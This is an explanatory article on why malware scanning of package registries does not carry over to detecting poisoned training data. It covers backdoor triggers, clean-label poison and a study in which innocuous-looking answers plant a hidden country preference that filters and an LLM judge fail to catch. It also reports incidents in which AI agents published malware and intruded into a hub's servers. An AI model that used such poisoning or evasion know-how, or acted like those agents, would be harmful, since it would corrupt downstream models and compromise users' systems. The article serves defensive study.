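# Why malware scanning of package registries does not carry over to scanning data for poison

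## What is poisoned data, and why compare it with a malicious package?

Poisoned data is training data that an attacker has made or altered so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker does not need access to the model and can leave a file where other people will find it and train on it. Developers of language models share such training files on a very large scale. Programmers have faced a similar problem for longer. They build software with packages from strangers, some of which are malicious, and an industry now scans those packages for malicious code. The obvious proposal is to scan training data in the same way.

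### Packages and datasets

A package registry is a public service from which developers download reusable code. npm hosts JavaScript packages, and PyPI, the Python Package Index, hosts Python packages. A programmer whose program needs to read spreadsheets will usually use an existing package, which in turn uses other packages. Programmers call these packages dependencies, and an installer fetches all of them with one command. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), users create some 700 to 800 new projects on PyPI every day.

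A package affects its user by running. *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (2022) explains that malicious code can run either during installation, through an install script, or later, when the user's program loads the package. npm recently made installation safer. Since version 12, which GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced in July, npm runs dependencies' install scripts only if the developer has explicitly allowed them. The rest of the package's code still runs when a program calls it, since that is what the developer downloaded it for.

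Developers share training data and models through a dataset hub, much as they share code through a package registry. The best-known hub, Hugging Face, had 13 million users in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). According to its *Hub documentation*, the site holds more than a million public datasets and three million models, and a developer can load a dataset with one line of code.

A file of questions and answers affects its user through training, not by running code. A language model's weights, a very large set of numbers, determine what text it produces in response to a prompt. During training, a program compares the model's output with each example and adjusts the weights slightly to make that example more likely. These adjustments add up over thousands of examples, and they remain in the weights even if the developer then deletes the dataset.

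Developers usually train a model in stages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, describes the common order, in which developers first pretrain the model on huge quantities of raw internet text and then fine-tune it. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller body of material chosen for a particular purpose. Much of this material is instruction data, which pairs prompts with desired answers for the model to imitate. Developers also use preference pairs, each with two answers to one prompt and a label marking the better one. Usually, a separate model learns to predict these labels, and the language model then learns to write answers that the separate model scores highly. A preference label therefore affects the language model indirectly. It adds no text and only determines which of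 two existing answers the model should come to resemble.

### The vocabulary of poisoning

The first known poisoning attack, from 2006, misled a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Signatures are the fixed patterns or file fingerprints that malware scanners use to identify known malicious code. Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning broadly, as any attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. Some poison changes a model's behavior in general. Other poison plants a backdoor, which is unwanted behavior that the model shows only when a certain cue, called the trigger, is present.

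*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) presents a version of the standard example, which comes from image recognition. An attacker adds a small red square to a few training pictures and labels them "dog". The trained model recognizes a horse correctly until someone puts a red square on the horse, and then it answers "dog". The attacker wants this trigger to cause the wrong answer, but also wants the model to perform as well as before on every picture without it, so that ordinary testing doesn't reveal the attack. With a language model, the trigger can be a word, a phrase, or just the mention of a subject.

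Poisoned examples also differ in whether their answers or labels are correct. In dirty-label poison they are wrong, as when a hostile review is marked as favorable, while in clean-label poison they are correct. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) applied both to instruction data, and its clean-label examples were often texts that only just deserved the label "positive". A reviewer who checks each label against its text will catch the hostile review but pass the marginal one. However, clean-label attacks need more samples. In the experiments of *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), dirty-label poison matched or beat clean-label poison with at least 25 times fewer samples.

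Those experiments involved sorting texts into categories, where each input has one correct label. An open-ended prompt, such as a request for a story, has many acceptable answers, so an attacker has plenty of choice even without using a wrong one.

### A stolen password and a shifted opinion

In March 2026, attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM, a popular Python package for calling language models. They had obtained a publishing credential through an earlier attack on another tool. The altered versions searched the user's machine for passwords, keys and cloud credentials and sent them to a remote server.

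For *Phantom Transfer*, a research paper, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built a poisoned dataset that can be compared with that package. It is one of several collections of short, ordinary questions and answers they made, and it makes models favor the United Kingdom. One answer converts 15 degrees Celsius to 59 degrees Fahrenheit, and another defines an API as "a software intermediary". A model that favored the United Kingdom wrote the answers, and the researchers discarded every example in which their filters detected the country or the preference. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the rest and asked it 50 differently worded questions about its favorites. It named the United Kingdom about half the time, while models trained on a clean version of the data almost never did.

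A notice on Openwall's security mailing list (2026) traced the harm in LiteLLM 1.82.8 to a single named file of 34,628 bytes. Removing that file stops the package from stealing. The United Kingdom dataset has no comparable part to remove. No entry mentions the country, each answer is a reasonable response to its question, and Draganov and colleagues consider it an open question which features of the text carry the preference. The effect also depends on which model is trained on the data. When the researchers trained different models on one dataset of 20,000 examples favoring Ronald Reagan, Qwen3-14B named him in 96% of answers and Gemma 4 12B in 6%.

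Poisoned data also takes longer to do harm. LiteLLM 1.82.8 did its damage the next time Python started on the victim's machine. Installing the package was enough, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, whereas version 1.82.7 stole nothing until a program loaded it. Downloading the dataset does nothing. Training on it changes the model's weights, but no recognizable harm occurs until someone asks the finished model a question that its new opinion affects. That may be months later, and the person asking may never have heard of the dataset. npm's remedy of switching off install scripts has no equivalent here, because many packages still work without those scripts, but a developer cannot use a training set without training on it.

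Almost anyone could observe the harm in the LiteLLM case. *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts how Callum McMahon, who reported the malware to PyPI, confirmed it by downloading the package afresh into an isolated container and looking inside. Thirteen users sent reports, and PyPI quarantined the package 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. Detection is not always this fast. In 2018 a malicious change to event-stream, a JavaScript package with nearly two million downloads a week, went unnoticed for almost two months, although the evidence was in the package all that time for anyone who opened it.

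A person who opens the United Kingdom dataset sees correct answers. The samples looked harmless to Draganov and colleagues, though they did not formally test whether other human readers would notice a pattern. The trained model is a better place to look. When the researchers directly questioned a model trained on their Reagan data, a second language model reading the replies judged that "something is off" in 100% of cases, compared with 30% for a model without the poison. The same questioning worked much less well on models with a backdoor, where the effect is not always on. This method also requires someone to train a model on the data first, and an odd reply does not identify which training file caused it.

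### What a scanner relies on

Despite these differences, poisoned data and malicious packages spread in similar ways. Vassilev and colleagues note that AI, being software, inherits the software supply chain's reliance on third parties, and that collecting data adds new dependencies. Packages and datasets both come from strangers, and programs often download them with no person watching. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest, and users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times before the quarantine. Reuse by other packages increases the exposure. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) reports Daniel Hnyk's finding that 2,337 other packages depended on LiteLLM, and that 88% of them had version requirements that would have allowed the bad release.

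Poisoned data can spread in a similar way. A model fine-tuned on a poisoned file may write training data for the next model, and *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) shows that a model's preference can pass to another through faithful paraphrases of unrelated text. This is a form of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's trait from data that does not mention it. Checking a file once at the hub, before thousands of people download it, would be as valuable for datasets as for packages. Whether such a check can work depends on three conditions that developers of malware scanners can mostly take for granted.

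One condition is that the harm is contained in the file. Malicious packages mostly meet it, because even those that fetch their worst code after installation contain the instruction to fetch it. The harm from a poisoned dataset depends partly on what the downloader does with it. Draganov and colleagues found that the strength of their attack depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number. Using 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. A developer who mixes the same file into a larger collection may therefore get a weaker effect, or none, and a scanner at the hub cannot detect what the file will be mixed with.

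A scanner also needs the harm to leave a recognizable sign, such as a signature or behavior that few legitimate packages need, like reading a user's keys and then contacting an unknown server. A scanner's true positive rate is the share of bad items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of good items it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a scanner that flags everything has a perfect true positive rate. Among other filters, Draganov and colleagues used an LLM judge, a language model asked to rate or classify examples. When they did not tell it what the attack was, it flagged 1.2% of the examples in the poisoned United Kingdom dataset and 7.8% of those in a clean one, so a flag, if anything, suggested that an example was clean.

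The remaining condition is agreement on what counts as harm. Nobody argues that a package for calling language models should send its users' passwords to a stranger. Some software cases are disputed, such as "protestware", in which maintainers build a political protest into their own packages, but these are few compared with clear cases of theft. People disagree far more often about whether an opinion or preference is harmful. A fondness for the United Kingdom is not wrong in itself, and a dataset written by British volunteers might produce one in a model without any attacker. A label that marks the blunter of two answers as better could be the result of sabotage or taste. A reviewer has to know something about who made such data and why before calling it poisoned, and the text of the file may not include that information.

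## How do registries find malicious packages, and how well does it work?

All three conditions usually hold for malicious packages, yet scanners still miss some of them and flag many harmless ones. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (Duan, Alrawi and colleagues, 2020) compared npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, and found that all three registries published packages with little or no review. Scanning therefore mostly happens after a package is public. A program picks out suspicious packages, a person examines them, and the registry removes the ones it agrees are malicious. Scanning methods differ mainly in the evidence they give that person.

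### Fingerprints and pattern rules

The method that takes the least work compares a new file with known malware. The scanner makes a hash, a short string of characters computed from the file's contents, and looks for it in a list of hashes of known malware. Identical files have the same hash, so a reviewer has almost nothing to check after a match. But if an attacker changes a single character, the hash changes and the scanner no longer recognizes the file.

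Hashes still catch careless attackers, who often publish one package under several names. Sejfia and Schäfer (2022), in *Practical Automated Detection of Malicious npm Packages*, describe Amalfi, an npm scanner that leaves the package's name and version number out of the hash because those always differ between copies. On one day in August 2021, it matched 17 packages this way. But Gobbi and Kinder (2024), in *GENIE*, found no further matches when they compared the hashes of 75 recently removed packages with a copy of the whole npm registry. They suspect that npm was already removing exact copies.

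Pattern rules match fragments of a file rather than the whole file, so they still match after small changes. Many scanners use YARA, a language for writing such rules. One YARA rule in *MalWuKong* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) matches a file only if it contains a command that reads details of the user's machine, a command that sends data out, and a keyword such as an attacker's known web address. The reviewer gets the matching lines and can read the code around them. A rule that is too broad also flags harmless code. Li and colleagues criticize GuardDog, an open-source scanner, for a rule that matches any Python file that encodes and decodes text in Base64, a common format that many harmless programs use.

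Ordinary antivirus software is a poor substitute for scanners designed for packages. The same researchers submitted 100 known malicious npm packages to VirusTotal, a service that runs more than 40 antivirus engines. It identified 12 correctly, missed 51, and reported the wrong kind of malware for the other 37. Antivirus engines mostly work on compiled programs, but npm and PyPI packages consist largely of source code.

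### Following data through the code

Static analysis looks at what code would do if it ran. The analyzer first breaks the code into its grammatical parts to tell a command from the same word in a comment. It then searches for commands that malware tends to need. Duan and colleagues labeled by hand the standard functions of each language that use the network, read or write files, start other programs, or generate new code while the program runs.

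Harmless packages use all of these functions too, so the connections between them are more informative. If data flows from a file to the network, the package may be stealing something. If it flows from the network to a function that executes code, the package is downloading instructions and running them. Attackers who took over eslint-scope, a JavaScript package with millions of weekly downloads, added code that fetched instructions from a public text-sharing site and ran them. An analyzer that reports such a flow shows the reviewer where the data enters, where it leaves and which lines connect the two.

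Gobbi and Kinder used data flows to write signatures that still match when the code's wording changes. In May 2022 they downloaded the latest versions of more than 1.8 million npm packages. A month later they checked which packages npm's security team had replaced with a warning notice, and retrieved the removed code from their own copies. That gave them 75 usable malicious packages, which they sorted into 12 groups by behavior. For each group they wrote a query in CodeQL, a tool that lets a programmer search code as if it were a database. Each group took an analyst about 30 to 45 minutes.

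The 12 queries found another 125 malicious packages in the snapshot. Gobbi and Kinder confirmed every one by hand and had no false alarms, and npm replaced all but one with a warning. Only four of the queries found these packages, and one of them found 91. The researchers wrote each query to closely match one known kind of attack, which explains the lack of false alarms but also means the queries can't find new kinds of attack. Nobody knows how many malicious packages the snapshot contained, so the study gives no true positive rate.

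Attackers can also obfuscate their code, which means rewriting it to be hard to read without changing what it does. CodeQL often cannot follow data through obfuscated code, though it can recognize common styles of obfuscation. Obfuscation alone doesn't prove malice, since some companies use it to protect a paid product. Many attackers don't obfuscate their code at all. *On the Feasibility of Cross-Language Detection of Malicious Packages* (2023) reports 58 previously unknown malicious packages among ten days of uploads to npm and PyPI, of which only ten were obfuscated. That count includes only packages that the scanners caught, so the true share of malicious packages that are obfuscated may be higher.

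Obfuscation works when attackers do use it. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) automatically rewrote malicious Python packages without changing their behavior, and the new versions got past several leading detectors 87% of the time.

### Names, dates and install scripts

A scanner can flag suspicious packages without studying their code closely, by using metadata such as the name, author, publication dates and dependencies. Duan and colleagues flagged packages whose names resembled those of popular ones, or whose authors had published malware before. Imitating a popular name, called typosquatting, catches programmers who mistype. Sejfia and Schäfer give the example of "mogodb", one letter short of "mongodb", which people were installing about two million times a week. Someone published two versions of "mogodb" less than a millisecond apart. Both had an install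 script that sent the name of the victim's computer to a remote server, and npm removed them within minutes.

Install scripts get special attention because they can run without further action by the user. In the 75 malicious packages that Gobbi and Kinder collected, almost all the malicious code ran during installation. A scanner can flag every package with an install script and search the script for network commands, and a reviewer usually has only a short file to read. But many legitimate packages also need install scripts, for instance to compile code or download a missing component, so having one is weak evidence that a package is malicious.

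Changes between versions can be more revealing. The web framework jasmin had been inactive for years when a new version appeared that read password fields, encoded data and accessed browser cookies. A web framework might reasonably do all of these things, but the previous version had done none of them. The new code was sending users' passwords to an attacker.

Amalfi uses such changes as input to classifiers, programs that learn from labeled examples to tell malicious packages from harmless ones. Its eleven measurements include network access, install scripts and the time since the last version. Sejfia and Schäfer trained the classifiers on 643 malicious package versions, which npm gave them from its archive, and 1,147 harmless versions of the same packages. They then ran three kinds of classifier on all 96,287 public package versions that appeared on npm in one week. Each day they inspected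 the flagged packages for at most five minutes each and retrained the classifiers on the results.

Researchers found 95 malicious package versions that nobody had reported, and npm removed them all. On the first day, their best classifier raised 932 false alarms. That count is probably too high, because the researchers couldn't inspect every flagged version and counted the ones they skipped as false alarms. By the last day, after retraining, the classifier raised nine false alarms among 17,063 versions. The trade-off was that it missed many malicious versions. In a separate test on the labeled archive, the same kind of classifier caught 43% of the malicious versions.

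### Running the package and watching it

Dynamic analysis avoids the problem of unreadable code by running it. Duan and colleagues installed each package in an isolated container, ran any compiled programs that came with it, loaded it as a user's program would, and called its functions. A monitoring tool recorded which files the package opened, which programs it started and which internet addresses it contacted. Their rules flagged packages that contacted an unexpected address, read the files where users keep their keys, or started an unexpected process, such as a program that mines cryptocurrency. Such a log can be nearly conclusive evidence of malware, for example when a package that is supposed to format dates opens the user's private keys and then contacts an unknown server.

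The sandbox only records what happens during the test, though. Malicious code may wait for a certain date or kind of machine, or sit in a function that the test never calls correctly. Zheng, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Detection of Open Source Software Supply Chain Poisoning Attacks*, tried to make more of this code run with OSCAR, a system that works out what kind of input each function expects and then calls as many functions as it can with plausible values. They argue that most attackers want their code to run easily, since complicated conditions reduce the number of victims. Their approach is therefore likely to work better against mass attacks than against an attack aimed at a particular company.

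OSCAR rarely flagged harmless packages that looked suspicious, for example because they contained obfuscated code. Its false positive rate on these packages was 2.57% on npm and 1.23% on PyPI, while the other tools tested averaged 34.63% and 41.10%. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, has run OSCAR on its own copies of both registries since January 2023. In 18 months, OSCAR found 10,404 malicious packages on npm and 1,235 on PyPI.

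Duan and colleagues combined metadata, static and dynamic analysis in a system called MalOSS and applied it to more than a million packages. They revised their rules as they inspected the results, and reported 339 new malicious packages. The registries confirmed and removed 278 of them, or 82%. Three of those had more than 100,000 downloads each. The study shows that the methods find real malware on a large scale, but it gives no false positive rate, so it is hard to estimate how much work a registry would face if it ran MalOSS every day.

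The confirmation rate also varied by registry. PyPI removed all seven reported packages, RubyGems 252 of 291, and npm only 19 of 41. Some of the difference came from registries' uncertainty about what to forbid. Duan and colleagues found that registries had no clear policy on when collecting information about users becomes stealing it, and Sejfia and Schäfer later noted that npm had rejected some of the MalOSS labels.

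### Why PyPI switched its scanner off

In 2020, PyPI began piloting its own malware scanner, which used four YARA rules to look for suspicious commands in setup.py, the file that runs when a user installs certain Python packages. By 2022, the administrators had switched it off. Duc-Ly Vu, Zachary Newman and John Speed Meyers investigated why in *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*. That summer, they interviewed two people from PyPI's maintainer community who had built or operated the scanner, and one academic who studies malicious packages. The sample was small, but fewer than ten people were directly involved in scanning PyPI for malware.

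Both maintainers said that the scanner raised so many false alarms that it had little or no value. To measure the problem, Vu and colleagues collected 168 malicious packages, 1,430 popular ones and 986 chosen at random. They treated the popular and random packages as harmless, reasoning that very few could be malicious. They tested PyPI's checks and two other static scanners, Microsoft's OSS Detect Backdoor and a research tool called Bandit4Mal. The table gives the percentage of packages for which each scanner raised at least one alert.

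| Scanner | Files checked | Malicious | Popular | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI's checks | setup.py only | 58.9 | 33.2 | 14.9 |
| PyPI's checks | all Python files | 85.7 | 94.2 | 67.8 |
| OSS Detect Backdoor | setup.py only | 50.6 | 41.7 | 33.1 |
| OSS Detect Backdoor | all Python files | 85.1 | 96.6 | 77.2 |
| Bandit4Mal | setup.py only | 66.7 | 79.5 | 70.2 |
| Bandit4Mal | all Python files | 90.5 | 96.6 | 84.6 |

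The false positive rates ranged from about 15% to 97%. When the scanners read every Python file, all three flagged a larger share of popular packages than of malicious ones. Much of this is due to size. The popular packages averaged more than 31,000 lines of code and the malicious ones about 1,400, so the popular packages had much more code that could match a rule.

Requiring several alerts before flagging a package did not solve the problem. PyPI's checks never raised more than three alerts for the setup.py file of a malicious package, but they raised 45 for one harmless package. A threshold of four would therefore have missed all the malware and still flagged harmless packages. The most useful rule checked for network use during setup, which was most common in malicious packages. Vu and colleagues only counted alerts, and they acknowledge that weighting alerts by type might work better.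 They also left out commercial scanners and tools that run the code, so their figures apply to simple static rules.

The interviews show that these scanners fell far short of what PyPI needed. An administrator was willing to spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports. Each week, PyPI received about 20,000 new releases and the administrators removed about 20 malicious packages. If each package took a minute to confirm, the real malware alone would fill the 20 minutes and leave no time for false positives. The administrators considered even a false positive rate of 0.01% too high. Vu and colleagues put the limit at 0.001% for a scanner that checks packages after publication, and even lower for one that holds packages back until they pass.

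This seems stricter than the workload alone justifies, since 0.01% of 20,000 releases is two false alarms a week. But the administrators had no time for even those two, and they did not want alerts in the middle of the night. A scanner that blocked a legitimate release would also require an appeals process. Running packages in a sandbox was unrealistic because PyPI had enough computing power but lacked the staff to keep the sandbox secure against the malware inside it.

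The administrators did not mind missing some malware, however. Many malicious packages had almost no downloads apart from those by programs that copy the entire registry, and the administrators believed a skilled attacker could get past any scanner. They mainly wanted to remove the steady stream of crude attacks. Vu and colleagues conclude that signatures, which researchers had largely abandoned in favor of more general methods, may suit a registry better than the newer tools.

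In practice, PyPI depended on outside security companies and independent researchers to scan its packages, sort through the false alarms and report what they found. They did this largely for publicity, and for a company selling security products, one announcement can be worth checking many harmless packages. PyPI's administrators then only had to confirm each report. They were wary of offering cash rewards because someone might plant malware and then report it to collect the money.

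### Why a small error rate produces so many false alarms

Malicious packages are so rare that even a scanner with a low false positive rate can raise mostly false alarms. Li and colleagues monitored npm and PyPI for five weeks in 2023 and identified 130 malicious packages among 169,640, or about one in 1,300. Suppose those were the only malicious packages and a scanner caught them all. If it also flagged 1% of the other 169,510, it would raise about 1,695 false alarms, and only about 7% of its alerts would be correct.

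The general formula is:

share of alerts that are real = (T × p) / (T × p + F × (1 − p))

Here T is the true positive rate, F is the false positive rate, and p is the share of packages that are malicious. When p is very small, the result depends mostly on how F compares with p. With F at 0.1%, the scanner would raise about 170 false alarms, and 43% of its alerts would be real. With F at 0.01%, it would raise about 17, and 88% would be real. The lowest false positive rate that Vu and colleagues measured, 14.9%, would produce more than 25,000 false alarms, which would take a reviewer about 420 hours at a minute each.

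The true number of malicious packages was probably higher than 130, since Li and colleagues could only count the ones they identified. But even if the real number were twice as high and the scanner caught them all, a 1% false positive rate would mean more than six false alarms for each malicious package.

Later scanners have come much closer to what PyPI needs. Montaruli and colleagues set their detector to a false positive rate of 0.1% and ran it on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. On an average day, it found 2.48 malicious packages and raised 2.18 false alarms, which comes to about 33 alerts a week. Reviewing them at a minute each would still take longer than the 20 minutes an administrator had in 2022, but a small paid team could easily handle the work.

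Montaruli and colleagues also tested their detector at a large company, where they allowed a false positive rate of 10%. The company used only 1,596 packages, so the detector raised just 1.24 false alarms a day. A company that uses a registry can therefore accept an error rate that would overwhelm the registry itself.

### What attackers did in 2026

npm 12, which blocks unapproved install scripts, became generally available on July 8, 2026, according to *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* (Trent, 2026). GitHub (2026), which owns npm, says the list of approved packages is stored in the project's files, so a whole team can share it. npm 12 also refuses by default to fetch dependencies from arbitrary web addresses. Blocking install scripts protects users even from malware that no scanner has identified, if the malware needs such a script to start.

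Some attackers were already using code that does not rely on install scripts. A week after the release, Microsoft (2026) described a compromise of several packages from AsyncAPI, a set of tools for describing how programs exchange messages. The malicious code ran when another program loaded one of the packages, so turning off install scripts did not stop it. In September, *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (The Hacker News, 2026) described a package that avoided install scripts in the same way and had recorded millions of downloads.

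*Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a worm that appeared on September 23. Attackers inserted it into two packages from the developer MemTensor, one on npm and one on PyPI. It did nothing during installation. On npm, it started when a user ran the program that the package extends and that program used its memory. On PyPI, it started when the package was loaded. The worm then searched the machine for passwords and access tokens, including those for npm, PyPI and Hugging Face.

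The worm could have used stolen publishing tokens to release infected versions of other packages, but investigators confirmed infections only in the original two. A scanner that looked only at install scripts could have missed the worm. The attackers' infected npm releases (0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25) alternated with clean ones (0.1.22 and 0.1.24), so even a correct scan result for one version would have been a poor predictor of the result for the next. The infected versions were gone from both registries by September 28.

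Attacks with less novel designs also escape detection. In October, The Hacker News' *Eight Malicious npm Packages Downloaded 40,767 Times Deliver Overlord RAT and Stealer* (2026) described an attacker who had been publishing on npm since August 2023. One of the eight packages, function-flag, accounted for 37,419 of the downloads. It first appeared in July 2024 and was still available when the article came out more than two years later. It used an install script, which is where scanners look first. In the latest version, the script appeared only to draw text in a decorative font, but the choice of font activated a hidden routine that downloaded and ran a program. Another package, function-color, contained no malicious code of its own but listed function-flag as a dependency, so a scanner could detect the problem only by checking dependencies.

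Malware can therefore survive for anywhere from hours to years. PyPI quarantined the altered LiteLLM versions within hours. When attackers took over several very popular npm packages in September 2025, security researchers noticed almost at once, partly because the attackers had used a well-known obfuscation tool badly. People still downloaded the bad versions more than 2.5 million times, according to JFrog's *New compromised packages identified in largest npm attack in history*. By contrast, *CHASE* (2026) describes a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. An attack on a popular package does damage quickly, but many people are in a position to notice it, whereas an obscure package can go unexamined for years.

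Malicious packages can also remain available after the registry removes them, because many organizations run mirrors, which are copies of PyPI for local users. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* that more than 72% of reported malicious packages stayed on mirrors for an extended period after their discovery.

Delay can also help defenders. Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes updates to a project's dependencies, now waits for a built-in period before suggesting a new release. This gives outside researchers time to find a problem before the update reaches most of the tool's users.

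### How one confirmed case helps find the next

The scanners that worked best were built using confirmed malware. Duan and colleagues based their first rules on earlier attacks, and Gobbi and Kinder could write their queries only because npm had already removed an example of each attack. Amalfi needed npm's archive, because npm takes malicious packages down as soon as it finds them and outsiders can rarely get copies afterward. PyPI also keeps the packages it removes, and Vu and colleagues recommended sharing them with identified researchers to help them build better tools.

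Learning from past cases also has weaknesses. Attackers copy one another, so an archive may contain many versions of a few attacks and hardly any of the others. Sejfia and Schäfer point out a further problem with Amalfi's daily retraining. They could not inspect tens of thousands of packages, so they labeled a package harmless if no classifier had flagged it. Any malware the classifiers missed went into the training data as an example of a safe package, which might have made the next day's classifiers more likely to miss similar malware.

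Defenders can also create new training examples by obfuscating known malicious packages. Montaruli and colleagues trained their detector on such examples, which made it 2.5 times as robust against obfuscation. The effect on real uploads was smaller. Among 122,398 PyPI packages, the retrained detector found six more obfuscated malicious packages than the original but missed two unobfuscated ones that the original found.

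New examples are useful only if they are labeled correctly, and a person can usually tell whether a package is malicious by reading its code. Sejfia and Schäfer took five minutes or less per package, and npm's security team agreed with them about every package they reported.

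## What do dataset hubs scan, and what does a clean result mean?

Files on a dataset hub can also contain malicious code, and Hugging Face scans for it with much the same methods as the package scanners. It scans both models and datasets, since it stores both in repositories, which are folders that also keep earlier versions of their files.

### What Hugging Face runs on an upload

The broadest check is an antivirus scan. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub runs every file through ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, each time someone commits a change to a repository. ClamAV looks for signatures of known malware, and the file then gets a badge, usually within a few minutes. A file without a badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. If any file is unsafe, the hub puts a notice on the repository, which warns users but doesn't remove the file.

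Pickle files need a different check. Pickle is a Python format for saving objects, and PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, saves weights in it by default. A pickle file consists of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object. The instructions can import and call a function, so a malicious pickle can run an attacker's code as soon as someone loads the file, much as a malicious install script can when someone installs a package.

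Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes a scanner that reads a pickle file's instructions without executing them. It lists everything the file imports and highlights suspicious items. Hugging Face staff member mcpotato made a deliberately dangerous pickle for the test repository *42-eicar-street*. ClamAV labeled it "No virus", while the pickle scan listed an import of eval, a Python function that executes text as code. The two checks may overlap more now, because Cisco has since supplied the hub with an updated ClamAV engine with custom detection features.

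Another program, TruffleHog, searches each upload for passwords and access keys published by mistake. It tests the keys it finds, and according to Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning*, the hub emails the uploader only about keys that work.

Hugging Face also shows scan results from outside companies, two of which are described in its *Third-party scanner* pages. Protect AI's Guardian looks for exploits in pickle files and in models saved by Keras, another training library. JFrog's scanner examines the code it finds inside model files more closely because, as Hugging Face notes, such code is not always malicious. In October 2025 Hugging Face added VirusTotal and announced that it was continuously scanning all of its more than 2.2 million public model and dataset repositories with it.

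### Code hidden in AI files

These methods transfer well because the scanners still look for code that does something recognizable when it runs. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, tested this on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, the company that also runs OSCAR. Their system, MalHug, extracted code from model files and from loading scripts, Python programs that came with some datasets and prepared the data for use. It then searched for risky functions and followed the data between them, as the better package analyzers do. It also used YARA rules to cover malicious commands and obfuscated code that this analysis could miss.

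In just over three months, MalHug examined 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets. It found 91 malicious models and nine malicious loading scripts. One script stole passwords saved in the Chrome browser and sent them to a remote server. Another sent out details of the user's computer and its running programs. The researchers could confirm such cases by reading the code, and could also tell which files were only demonstrations by other security researchers.

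False alarms are a problem for hubs as well as package registries. More than nine in ten of the risky function calls on MalHug's initial list were to getattr, which looks up part of a Python object by name. Hugging Face labels getattr unsafe, but Zhao and colleagues found no malicious use of it. A scanner that only checks which functions a file imports would therefore flag a lot of ordinary programming, the same problem PyPI's administrators had with their four rules.

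### Malicious files that passed

The pickle scanner has also missed real malware. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* describes two malicious models that the security company ReversingLabs found on the hub. The scanner probably missed them because their creators had compressed them in an unusual format.

ReversingLabs also found a weakness in how the scanner, Picklescan, handled broken files. Picklescan scanned a file only after checking that it was a valid pickle. Python runs each instruction as it reads the file, without checking the whole file first, so malicious instructions can run before Python reaches the broken part and stops. ReversingLabs reported the problem on January 20, 2025, and Hugging Face quickly removed the models.

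This was a mismatch between the scanner and the program whose behavior it was meant to predict. Developers can correct such a mismatch once they know about it, but lists of dangerous imports are harder to complete. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) criticizes the hub's scanners for leaving users with little protection. Hugging Face itself warns that its pickle scan is "not 100% foolproof" and that the company maintains its lists on a best-effort basis. In its documentation, Hugging Face suggests listing the allowed imports instead and flagging any file that uses others.

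Attackers have since found ways around both pickle and its scanners. In 2024 Zhao and colleagues classed GGUF, a format for running language models on a personal computer, as secure because loading a GGUF file does not run code from it. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on November 26, which found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads in total. In two of these, the attacker had hidden a Windows program in the model file. The attacker later altered the template that formats each conversation so that the model would output a request for the user to run a command that started the program. Düzgün found that antivirus engines did not recognize the program in its compressed form.

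Two days earlier, JFrog had caught an AI agent publishing password-stealing code disguised as a model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the same account published a second model five hours later. This one contained no weights, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. The hub disabled all 13 repositories involved that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

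In each of these cases, someone eventually opened the file and found the malicious part. Düzgün could publish signatures for the hidden program and a tool that rebuilds a clean file without changing the model's weights. The scanners had missed something specific, and their developers can now add a check for it.

### The end of loading scripts

For years, a dataset could include a loading script, a program that Hugging Face's datasets library ran by default when a developer loaded the dataset. Only 6,578 (3.7%) of the 176,386 datasets that Zhao and colleagues examined had such a script, but all nine of the malicious datasets they found relied on one.

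Version 4.0 of the library, released in July 2025, removed support for loading scripts and, unlike npm 12, gave developers no way to approve exceptions. Most datasets were unaffected because they were already plain data files, such as tables of text. Older versions of the library lack this protection, and models on the hub can still include code that runs if the user allows it.

The change also did not cover all of Hugging Face's own servers, which process uploaded datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion in July 2026 that began with a malicious dataset. An autonomous AI agent used flaws in the processing software to run code on one of these servers, collected credentials there and moved into several internal systems. The HDF Group's *When an HDF5 file points outside itself* adds that one flaw only let the attacker read files on the server, while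 another, in how the software handled templates, let it run code. Hugging Face closed both and found no evidence that the attacker had altered public models or datasets.

Closing these routes makes a question-and-answer dataset much less likely to harm the computer that opens it, but does not change the text or its effect on a model trained on the data.

### One repository with two files

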